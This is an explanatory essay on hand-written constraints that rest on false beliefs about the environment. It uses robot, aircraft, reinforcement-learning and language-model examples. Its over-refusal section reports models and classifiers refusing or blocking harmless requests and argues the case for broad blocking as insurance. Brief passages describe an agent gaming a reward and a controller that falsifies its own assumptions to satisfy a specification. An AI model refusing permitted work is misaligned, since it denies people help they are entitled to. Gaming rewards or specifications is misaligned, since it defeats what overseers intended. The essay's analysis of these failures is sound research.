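# When hand-written constraints encode mistaken beliefs about the environment

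## What does it mean for a constraint to contain a belief about the environment?

People who build robots and AI systems usually limit what those systems may do. A factory caps the speed of a robot arm when someone stands nearby, a railway keeps train doors shut between stations, and a company gives a software assistant a list of commands it must never run. An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a learning program or a language model with tools. Its environment is everything outside it that determines what its actions lead to, including people. A constraint is a rule that forbids or limits actions regardless of the reward they would bring.

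Most constraints depend on a belief about the environment. Train doors must stay closed while the train is moving, but the door software cannot observe motion directly, so an engineer writes a rule about its speed reading. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) uses this example to show that the software rule keeps passengers safe only if certain assumptions about the sensor and the door mechanism hold. If the sensor sticks at zero, the software can follow its rule and still open the doors at speed. A constraint's environment assumption is the belief that must be true for the constraint to serve its purpose. A mistaken constraint aims to prevent a harm worth preventing, but its environment assumption is false.

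Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies between wards at night. The shortest route runs through a corridor, but the robot's designer banned it from going there, believing that the floor is wet every night. The cleaners have since moved their work to noon, and nobody told the designer. The corridor would save 5 minutes a trip, and the robot makes 40 trips a night. Each trip over a wet floor carries a 10% chance of a fall, and each fall loses 600 minutes, while a dry floor is safe. The ban now wastes time, and a robot that learned of the new schedule would have to choose between obeying the ban and acting on what it knew. Both problems depend on which part of the rule contains the belief.

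### Separating the harm from the belief

The corridor rule combines a harm to avoid (falling) with a belief about which actions cause it. Wet floors do still make the robot fall, but the part of the belief about when the floor is wet is out of date.

Software engineers have had a notation for assumptions about the environment since the 1990s, when Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated what people want from what the machine does. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) applies it to machine learning. In this notation, D, S ⊨ R means that the domain assumptions D and the specification S, which states what the machine must do, together guarantee the requirement R. If D is false, R may fail even though S looks correct. A failure can therefore come from a fault in the assumptions, the specification or the requirement itself, and each needs a different repair.

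For the hospital robot, R is that the robot does not fall, D is that the corridor is wet at night, and S is that the robot stays out of it. D is now false, but R still holds because a robot that never enters the corridor cannot fall there. Bennaceur and colleagues look for bad assumptions by generating scenarios in a driving simulator until a requirement breaks. They found this way that an automatic braking system failed with small children and in bad weather. This kind of search finds rules that protect too little, but it would miss the corridor rule unless someone had also written a requirement about delivery times.

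Often nobody has written down the assumption either. *HiddenLens* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unstated premises in software requirements, defines a hidden assumption as a proposition that is needed to implement a requirement correctly but is not stated in it. A requirement can be clear and unambiguous and still have a hidden assumption, as with "Stay out of the corridor at night," which does not mention water. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that software teams rarely document such assumptions in full.

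An aircraft accident in Warsaw in September 1993 involved a constraint of this sort. The Airbus A320's software locked the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help to brake the aircraft after landing) until the aircraft was on the ground, since neither should deploy in flight. The software had to infer from sensors whether the aircraft had landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The reversers needed the load on both gears. Lufthansa flight 2904 came in fast, in heavy rain, banked to the right. Its right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and its left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The crew had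 selected full reverse thrust five seconds before the left gear touched down, but they could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

The lock was not the only cause. The crew landed with a strong tailwind, and the investigators put much weight on the excess ground speed. Still, the lock rested on a belief about what an aircraft's sensors register once it has landed, and for several seconds the sensors did not register this even though the right and nose wheels were on the runway. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, also attributes the accident to an incorrect assumption, but it describes the reversers as depending on wheel speed, while the accident report describes a test of load alone.

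### The intended constraint and the written constraint

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, provides a more exact way to state the problem. At each step, the agent is in a state, which might include its location, the time of day and the condition of the floor, and it takes an action. The action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the environment, and earns a reward, a number that scores the step. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

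Let P(harm | s, a) be the true probability that harm follows action a in state s, and let δ be the highest probability that the designer will accept. The intended constraint is then

P(harm | s, a) ≤ δ.

The designer does not know P and has to estimate it from a model of the environment. The written constraint is a list of forbidden actions, containing every pair (s, a) for which the estimate P̂(harm | s, a) > δ. The agent often receives only this list, without the model or the limit δ behind it.

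If the model is accurate, the two constraints forbid the same actions. The written constraint is too strict if the model puts a safe action above the limit δ, and too lax if it puts a harmful action below it. An error in the model's estimate changes the list only if it moves the estimate across δ. For example, if the robot falls on 10% of trips over a wet floor but the designer thinks it falls on 30%, the designer would still write the same ban for any limit below 10%.

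One false belief can make a constraint both too strict and too lax. The corridor ban is too strict at night. If the robot also worked by day, under a rule that closed the corridor only at night, the same outdated belief would make the rule too lax at noon, when the floor is actually wet.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a written constraint that can be traced back to the beliefs that produced it. A water tank holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow. While its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litres flow out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The paper's algorithm turns this description into a ban on opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, would add 6 litres and fill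 a tank that already held 94.

The number 93 is right only if the belief about inflow is right. If the true inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second, the valve can safely open at any level up to 96, and the rule is too strict between 93 and 96. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening at 93 may add 9 litres and flood the room, so the ban should start above 90. In a building where the water pressure is higher at night than by day, the rule could be too lax at night and too strict by day.

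*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) discusses a car that approaches a stop sign and may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The formula for this includes the car's braking power. A car at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, but needs 50 metres if they slow it by only 4. So if the equations misdescribe the car, the constraint is wrong, even if it has been carefully proved. Fulton and colleagues say that such proofs usually require beliefs about where the relevant objects are, how other agents will decide, and what each action does physically. They argue that designers should state these beliefs explicitly and have the system check them while it runs.

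The usual notation for safety constraints doesn't show their assumptions about the environment. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes a constraint as a function of the policy alone. It notes that the function often also depends on the transition probabilities, which are the assumption about the environment, but omits them for simplicity.

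### Forms of constraint

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a safety cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

A limit on expected cost is not equivalent to the intended constraint defined above, which limits a probability, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that falls once on 10% of nights and a robot that falls ten times on 1% of nights both average 0.1 falls a night, but the first is ten times as likely to fall on a given night. Their method handles both kinds of limit, and they have used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation. The controllers then ran on the real machines without further training.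 Here the assumption about the environment is mostly in the simulator's physics, and no one would find it by reading a list of rules.

Constraints also differ in how strictly they apply. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from probabilistic ones, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and soft ones, which the agent may break at a penalty. The corridor ban is hard because the agent may not enter the corridor, however much time it would save. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that they require accurate models and tend to be conservative. This is awkward because the strictest constraints are also the ones that depend most on correct beliefs about the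 environment.

A shield is a component that blocks actions which a model of the environment marks as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance, and it either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. They prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks no more than it must, if the environment fits the model. When the environment does something the model rules out, their construction treats the situation as already won, so the shield permits every action from then on. But if a tank merely fills more slowly than the designer feared, the shield keeps blocking, because slow filling does not contradict a model that allows for fast filling.

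An agent that learns can hold several hypotheses about its environment. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability that the agent, or its designer, gives it before considering the evidence at hand. A robot with a high prior for "wet every night" and a low one for "cleaned at noon" can still revise these probabilities as it gathers evidence. Model misspecification means that the truth is not among the possibilities the model allows. Suppose the robot's model assumes that the floor is always wet at night and lets only its grip vary. The robot would then have to interpret a dry floor as a wet one with unusually good grip, and no amount of evidence would lead it to the right answer. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses the term differently, to mean that an agent trains in one environment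 and then works in an altered version of it.

### Faults that resemble a mistaken constraint

A rule can be bad even when its writer has no false beliefs about the environment. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) compares a customer service agent's written rules with the rules the business actually needs, and defines the gap as every combination of state and action on which the two disagree. Some of these gaps come from drafting errors. One airline rule offered compensation for a delay only to customers who wanted to change or cancel their flight, although the airline meant it for anyone with a delayed flight. Whoever wrote that rule may have understood delays perfectly well. The paper's definition is therefore broader than the gap created by a mistaken belief about the environment, which can remain even when the rule is drafted flawlessly.

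A badly chosen goal is a separate problem, and fixing it means changing the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what people wanted. If the hospital robot were rewarded for each trip, it could carry half-empty loads to make more trips, without ever going near a wet floor.

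People can also disagree about a constraint because their values differ. The designer and the night manager may both know that the floor is dry, but the designer may still want the corridor closed because patients sleep along it. Or they may agree that the chance of a fall is 10% but disagree about whether that is acceptable, which is a dispute about δ. Measuring the floor would settle a dispute about whether it is wet, but neither of these. Whether a measurement would settle a dispute is therefore a fairly good test of whether it is about beliefs or values, although real disputes often involve both.

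The hardest case to distinguish from a mistaken constraint is a rule that is right on average and wrong in one instance. *Law Informs Code* (2022) mentions a driver who obeys a traffic rule and so fails to get a dying passenger to hospital in time. The rule need not rest on a false belief, since it may well prevent harm on almost every other journey. If cleaners washed the corridor on 29 nights out of 30, and the designer knew it, the ban would likewise be wrong on the remaining night, and the sensible repair would be an exception. With cleaning at noon, the ban is wrong every night. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) observes, though, that rules reliably guide decisions with little effort only while certain important facts stay constant. If the cleaners had changed their schedule gradually, one night a week at first, the ban would have started as a good rule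 with a few exceptions and become a mistaken constraint without being rewritten.

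## What does a mistaken constraint cost?

When a constraint is too strict, the agent earns less than it safely could. To put a number on the loss, let V(C) be the highest average reward that any policy can earn in the real environment while it obeys a constraint C. The cost of a mistaken constraint is then

V(intended constraint) − V(written constraint).

The constraint the designer intended would let the hospital robot use the dry corridor, so the robot loses 200 minutes a night to the ban. The baseline is the intended constraint because an agent with no constraints could also gain by causing the harm the designer wanted to prevent. The formula omits some losses. A ban can keep the agent from gathering evidence that would show the ban is mistaken, and asking people for approval takes time.

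### A worked example with two routes

The corridor ban is absolute, but a constrained Markov decision process limits an average, so a false belief can reduce the reward by a little or a lot. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and carries 2 units of risk, while the slow route earns 6 and carries none. The robot's average risk must not exceed 1.

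Let p be the share of trips on which the robot takes the fast route. Its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its average risk is 2p. The reward grows with p, so the robot should make p as large as the limit allows. The limit requires 2p ≤ 1, so the robot takes the fast route on half of its trips and earns an average reward of 8.

Suppose the designer mistakenly believes that the fast route carries 4 units of risk. The written constraint becomes 4p ≤ 1, so the robot takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips and earns an average of 7 per trip, 1 less than it would under the correct constraint. Its true average risk is 0.5, half of what the designer was willing to accept.

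If the designer believes instead that the fast route carries 1 unit of risk, the written constraint is p ≤ 1, which always holds. The robot takes the fast route every time and earns 10, at an average risk of 2, twice the permitted amount. The formula gives 8 − 10 = −2, as if the mistake were a gain, because it counts only reward, which does not include the harm that the constraint was written to limit. The effect of a lax constraint should therefore be measured by excess risk as well as lost reward, and here the excess is 1 unit per trip.

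The same false belief can have a different effect under a different form of constraint. If the designer had limited the risk of each trip to 1, the robot would earn 6 even if the designer overestimated the fast route's risk, because the route's true risk of 2 already rules it out. Underestimating the risk would still let the robot take the fast route every time.

### The shadow price

To see how much a limit reduces reward, engineers often look at its shadow price, the extra reward the agent could earn for each unit the limit is loosened. With true beliefs and a limit of β instead of 1, the robot can take the fast route on a share β/2 of its trips. Its best average reward is then 6 + 4(β/2) = 6 + 2β, so the shadow price is 2. The shadow price stays at 2 until β reaches 2, when the robot takes the fast route on every trip and further loosening gains nothing.

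The standard method for solving constrained problems produces the same number by replacing the limit with a fine. For a limit of 1, the example's Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(2p − 1),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the fine for each unit of risk above the limit. The terms that contain p add up to (4 − 2λ)p. With a fine below 2, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, which breaks the limit. With a fine above 2, it does best by never taking it, which wastes the permitted risk. Only λ = 2 makes the robot indifferent between the routes, so that it can split its trips evenly and use the limit exactly. A learning program usually finds λ by adjustment, as Mankowitz and colleagues describe: it improves the policy against the current fine, then raises the fine if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

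If the designer believes that the fast route carries r units of risk, a fine of 4/r balances the two routes. The three beliefs compare as follows.

| Believed risk of the fast route | Share of trips on the fast route | Average reward | True average risk | Gain per unit of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 (too high) | 1/4 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (too low) | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

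In the last row, the robot has no slow trips left to switch, so loosening the limit gains nothing, but tightening it would lose 4 per unit.

The shadow price cannot show whether the constraint is mistaken, because its calculation doesn't use the true risk. A designer who believes the route carries 4 units of risk gets a shadow price of 1 whether the true risk is 4 units, which makes the constraint correct, or 2, which makes it too strict. In this example the shadow price is even misleading, since it is highest for the correct constraint and zero for the one that exposes people to twice the permitted risk.

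This number is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose two constraints rest on equally doubtful beliefs, but loosening one would gain a lot of reward and loosening the other would gain almost none. An engineer worried about lost reward should first check the belief behind the constraint with more to gain. The number doesn't help an engineer who is worried about lax constraints decide which to check first.

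### Strategies that nobody has thought of

The designer of the two-route robot knows both routes, so they can calculate the lost value. In most real environments nobody knows the best policy, so nobody knows V(intended constraint), and estimates of it based on familiar strategies will tend to be too low.

The game of Go illustrates how much can lie outside familiar practice. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, whose training began with records of games between human experts, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was given the rules but no human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

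That score overstates the harm done by human records, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two other comparisons in the paper separate these effects better. A network of the same design, trained on expert games, predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of corner moves and came to prefer some variations that human players had not used.

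Human records gave the earlier programs preferences, though, rather than constraints. AlphaGo started out favouring the moves that experts favour, but it could still play others, and its later games against itself changed its preferences. A constraint stays in place however much reward the agent could get by violating it. If DeepMind had forbidden every opening that no professional had played, no amount of training could have made up for losing them. AlphaGo Zero shows that experts can overlook good strategies even after centuries of play, so it's reasonable to expect that a rule written from expert practice will sometimes forbid one. But it doesn't show how much performance would be lost to any safety constraint, because a bad move in Go harms nobody and the program was given the exact rules of its environment.

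Cooling plants in large buildings are closer to the case at hand, because their operators set limits on comfort and equipment safety. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. It lists satisfying the constraints among the main challenges. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent worked on top of the existing controller, recommending setpoints, which are target values for the controller to hold. The agent ruled out unsafe actions, chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, and handed control back to the building's old operating sequence when no safe action was left.

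The agent saved about 13% of the energy at a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university campus while staying within the operators' limits. Some of the old hand-written sequence's waste was therefore recoverable without loosening any limit, which suggests that constraints don't explain every inefficiency. These results don't show how much more the agent could save under looser limits. To measure that, someone would have to run the plant again with a limit loosened and record the extra energy saved and whether anyone got too warm. How often the agent has to hand back control is easier to measure and could indicate that a limit is much too strict, since such a limit leaves the agent few permitted actions. But a correct limit in a difficult building would have the same effect.

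### Constraints that hold in training and fail afterwards

A limit that is too strict wastes energy, which an operator can see on the bill, but one that is too lax may look sound until the environment changes. Mankowitz and colleagues studied this in simulation with a cart balancing a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The agents had to perform a task, such as walking, while keeping a cost below a limit. The walker's cost depended on how fast its joints moved.

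They first trained ordinary constrained agents on ten tasks until the agents met their limits on average. Then they altered the bodies, for example by lengthening the walker's thighs or making the pole heavier, and ran the same policies again. The more a body differed from the one used in training, the less reward the agents earned and the more they exceeded their limits. The limits had not changed, but the policies had relied on assumptions about the body, such as thigh length, to meet them.

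Their remedy is to make the agent satisfy the limit in the worst of several environments. If 𝒫 is a set of possible environments, β the limit and c_t the cost at step t, the robust constraint is

max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ β,

where E_p is the average in environment p and γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. In the experiments 𝒫 held three variants of each body. The agent acted only in the standard environment, but at each step the simulator also worked out where the same action would have led in the variants, and the agent learned from the worst result. The researchers then tested it on nine or ten variants that it had not trained on.

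The comparison covered two learning algorithms and six tasks. With the first algorithm, the average overshoot fell from 0.18 for ordinary constrained agents to 0.10 for agents that were robust in both reward and constraint. With the second, it fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Agents trained for robustness in reward alone still overshot by 0.17 or 0.19, so robust performance did not guarantee robust safety. The agents robust in both also earned more reward on the altered bodies, 734 against 673 with the first algorithm and 752 against 599 with the second. These results are encouraging, but the remaining overshoot is not small, since the limit itself was only 0.1 or 0.115 on four of the tasks.

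One of the walker tasks shows the weakness of the shadow price in practice. The ordinary agents met their limit on the standard body, and their Lagrange multiplier quickly fell to 0. Someone watching the multiplier during training would have concluded that the constraint no longer mattered, but the same agents broke the limit on an altered body.

The robust agents on that task instead stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that they may have been too conservative. The two-route robot shows why. If the designer knows only that the fast route's risk is between 1 and 4, a robust plan has to allow for 4, and the robot earns 7. When the true risk is 2, the robot earns 1 less per trip than it safely could, just as it would if the designer had believed the risk was 4. Robust planning avoids a constraint that is too lax by accepting one that may be too strict. A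 milder version of the method, which averages over the variants instead of taking the worst, did nearly as well (an overshoot of 0.12), but its performance dropped when the changes became large.

Somebody also has to choose the variants. Mankowitz and colleagues chose theirs by hand and note that this is common, since practitioners often know which changes to expect. Assuming a range of thigh lengths is better than assuming a single one, but a body whose thigh length is outside the range can still break the limit.

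Kitamura and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, that the usual learning procedure with a Lagrange multiplier can get stuck on a poor policy when an agent must be robust in both reward and safety. The worst environment for reward may differ from the worst for safety, and the policy changes that would help in each can cancel out. Their algorithm works on either the reward or the constraint at each step, never on a weighted sum of them, and they proved that it finds a nearly optimal policy. It takes the set of possible environments as given, so choosing that set is still difficult.

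### The alignment tax

AI researchers often call what developers give up for safety the "alignment tax," a term with two senses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the broad sense in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. In this sense, the tax is whatever a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system, one that tries to do what people want, when an unaligned one would be cheaper or more capable. It may be money, time or performance, and Christiano worried that developers facing competition might refuse to give it up.

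The narrower sense of "alignment tax" comes from experiments on language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers and found that it did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. They called this drop in scores an alignment tax, and they reduced it by mixing some of the original training on ordinary text back in.

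Neither sense distinguishes the loss a correct constraint would cause from the extra loss caused by a mistaken one. In the two-route example, a robot earns 10 with no constraint and 7 under the strict mistaken constraint, so the total tax is 3. Keeping the risk at 1 accounts for 2 of this, a loss the designer meant to accept. The false belief accounts for the other 1.

Anthropic's Claude models allow an unusually direct measurement of the total effect of safeguards on performance, because the company releases the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for the June 2026 versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3.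 On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they scored 80.3 and 80.0, and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer, both scored 85.0. The stronger safeguards therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points on the first test and by almost nothing on the other two.

A larger gap appeared in September. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributes in a footnote to the cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. If that's right, the intended constraint would have blocked none of them, and the whole gap comes from blocking tasks that should have been allowed. If some of the tasks did resemble an attack, part of the gap comes from the safeguards working as intended. Someone would have to go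 through the blocked tasks to find out, because the score alone is not enough to tell.

### Over-refusal

The most familiar mistaken constraint in language models is the refusal of a harmless request, or over-refusal. A person asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program that is running, and the model declines to help with killing. For deliberate misuse, the chance that an answer leads to harm is roughly

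P(the asker means harm) × P(the answer makes the harm possible, if so).

A refusal can rest on a false belief about who is asking, about what the answer would cause, or both. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose is probably trying to avoid giving one, and a would-be poisoner gains little from a fact printed on the packet.

Röttger and colleagues (2023) built one of the first tests for this, *XSTest*. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, many of them because of an ambiguous word, and 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. The safe prompts were few and written by hand, so developers could easily improve their models until the test was no longer difficult.

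*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, is much larger. Language models wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models removed any that remained dangerous. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 that even strong models tended to refuse, plus 600 harmful prompts for contrast. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Because language models decided which prompts were harmless, the benchmark will not reveal any mistakes about harm that those models share with the models under test.

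A model trained to refuse decides from the request whether the user means harm, then either helps fully or declines. OpenAI moved away from this approach with *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), whose training method judges the safety of the answer instead. It penalises an unsafe answer in proportion to how severe the harm would be, and it rewards help of any kind, including a partial answer or a safer alternative. Much less then depends on the model's guess about the user's intent, but the model still needs a correct belief about what its answer would cause.

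OpenAI reports that the change made answers to dual-use requests (those with both harmful and legitimate uses) safer, made the remaining failures less severe, and greatly increased helpfulness. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with the older o3, which differs in many other ways, but controlled experiments also support these findings. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on safe completions that also covers agents.

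Another way to reduce the harm from a mistaken constraint is to make refusals more useful without changing which requests are refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, so that it still declines but also explains why and offers something constructive. This helps a person whose harmless request is refused, although they still don't get the answer.

By late 2026, models rarely refused harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often each model declined harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, across 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic gives the models additional instructions, including some about safety, on the claude.ai website but not through the programming interface (API).

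| Model | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered |

The same document reports how often the models responded safely to harmful prompts, and some over-refusal brought no gain in safety. On the API, Sonnet 5 refused far more harmless prompts than Fable 5 but handled harmful ones no better (96.67% safe responses against 96.94%), so its extra refusals look like errors. Other refusals did come with a gain in safety. Adding the website's instructions to Fable 5.1 raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 0.34%, and its safe responses to harmful ones from 94.67% to 99.53%.

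The trade-off is clearer when models act as agents on security tasks. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had found the reverse with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

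The figures in the table all leave out the classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers while the model is in use. When a classifier is triggered on Fable, a less capable Claude model takes over the request. Much of the over-refusal now comes from these classifiers. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions. Outside testers triggered them more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

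A model that declined 0.01% of harmless prompts in one test declined almost every request in two fields when deployed as a product. Training gives the model a habit of refusing, which it can weigh against the details of a request, but the classifier is a constraint that blocks the request regardless of how well the model would have assessed it.

The harm from a wrong block depends on what the user gets instead. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first is more relevant to a student who only needs a decent explanation, and the second to someone whose problem only the stronger model could solve.

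### Overcaution as a premium

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew that most of these queries were harmless and expected to frustrate legitimate users, but the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and such a person can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

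Blocking a whole class of requests can be justified in the same way as insurance, as a way of accepting frequent small losses to avoid a rare disaster. Suppose that blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm, that answering a dangerous one does an expected H units, and that a share q of requests are dangerous. Blocking every request does less harm than answering every request if qH > 1 − q. If one request in a million is dangerous, H must be greater than 999,999. An epidemic could do that much harm, so the rule could be justified even if 999,999 of every million requests it blocks are harmless. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a constraint is mistaken, because the designer may be right about both q and H.

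The reply holds only as long as no narrower rule would give the same protection. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, exempted harmless uses in detail and retrained it. Blocks on biology queries fell by about 85%, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use requests. A better classifier could therefore do without most of the original blocks. They may not have been a mistake in June, though, because the better classifier did not exist yet. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have kept it from every user, including biologists.

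I find that defence fairly convincing for the launch and weaker the longer a wide margin stays in place.

 

Anthropic has not removed the margin entirely. After the August update, questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity as well because the model was more capable, while working to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats that strong safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone, and directs biologists and security researchers to apply for Mythos.

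The beliefs behind the premium are also hard to check. Anthropic's estimate of H draws on its own tests of what the model can do, and its estimate of q draws on evidence that hostile groups and states exist. A year without an attack would be just as likely if nobody had tried as if the safeguards were working.

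## What happens to a robot when its designers' assumptions fail?

In robotics, reactive synthesis requires designers to write down their beliefs about the environment, which makes those beliefs easier to check. The designer describes a task in formal logic, and a program builds a controller that provably carries it out. The designer must also describe how the environment may behave, because no controller can guarantee much if the environment may do anything. For example, a robot cannot be sure of reaching a loading bay if an obstacle may follow it and block every route.

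### Guarantees with a condition

Many engineers write these specifications in a form called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1):

φ_e → φ_s.

Here φ_e lists the assumptions about the environment, φ_s lists what the robot guarantees, and the arrow means "if φ_e is true, then φ_s is true." Both lists can include starting conditions, safety conditions (which must hold at every step), and liveness conditions (which must keep coming true). A specification for the hospital robot might assume that the lift keeps returning to each floor, and guarantee that the robot never enters an occupied room and keeps returning to the pharmacy.

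In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If a technician switches the lift off for good, the assumption becomes false, and any behaviour then satisfies the specification, including driving into an occupied room. The proof is still correct, and the robot may well go on behaving sensibly because its controller hasn't changed, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

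A controller can exploit an assumption by making it false. If the specification assumes that a door stays open and the robot can close it, the robot can satisfy the specification by closing the door and delivering nothing. Researchers have developed "cooperative" synthesis to build controllers that avoid breaking their own assumptions, but this doesn't help when a person closes the door.

### Repairing an assumption while the robot works

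*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a system that detects when an assumption is violated and repairs the robot's plan. In the simplest example, a robot must get from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The obstacle stands in a walkway, and the designer assumes it will stay there, so the robot plans to use an aisle instead. The assumption is violated when the obstacle moves into the aisle.

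The system first has to detect the violation. At each step, it records the skill the robot was using and the state of the environment before and after. A logic solver then checks whether this record contradicts a safety assumption. Here it contradicts "if the obstacle is in the walkway, it will still be there at the next step," so the robot stops moving.

Next, the system relaxes the assumption ψ by replacing it with "ψ or r," where r describes the change it has just observed. Under the new assumption, the obstacle may either stay in the walkway or do exactly what it did this time. The system then tries to build a new controller, starting from the current situation.

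A weaker assumption allows the environment to do more, so there may be no controller that can guarantee the task. In that case, the system searches for new skills by randomly changing where the robot's existing skills start and end, looking for changes that make the task achievable again. A motion planner checks whether the robot can physically perform the new skills. In the example, the system finds a route through the walkway that the obstacle has just left. If the search finds nothing, the robot stops and the system reports to the user.

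An earlier method handled this example by asking the user to add an assumption that the obstacle would keep leaving the aisle, then having the robot wait for it to leave. This replaces one belief about the obstacle with a more optimistic one. Meng and Kress-Gazit instead expand what the robot can do.

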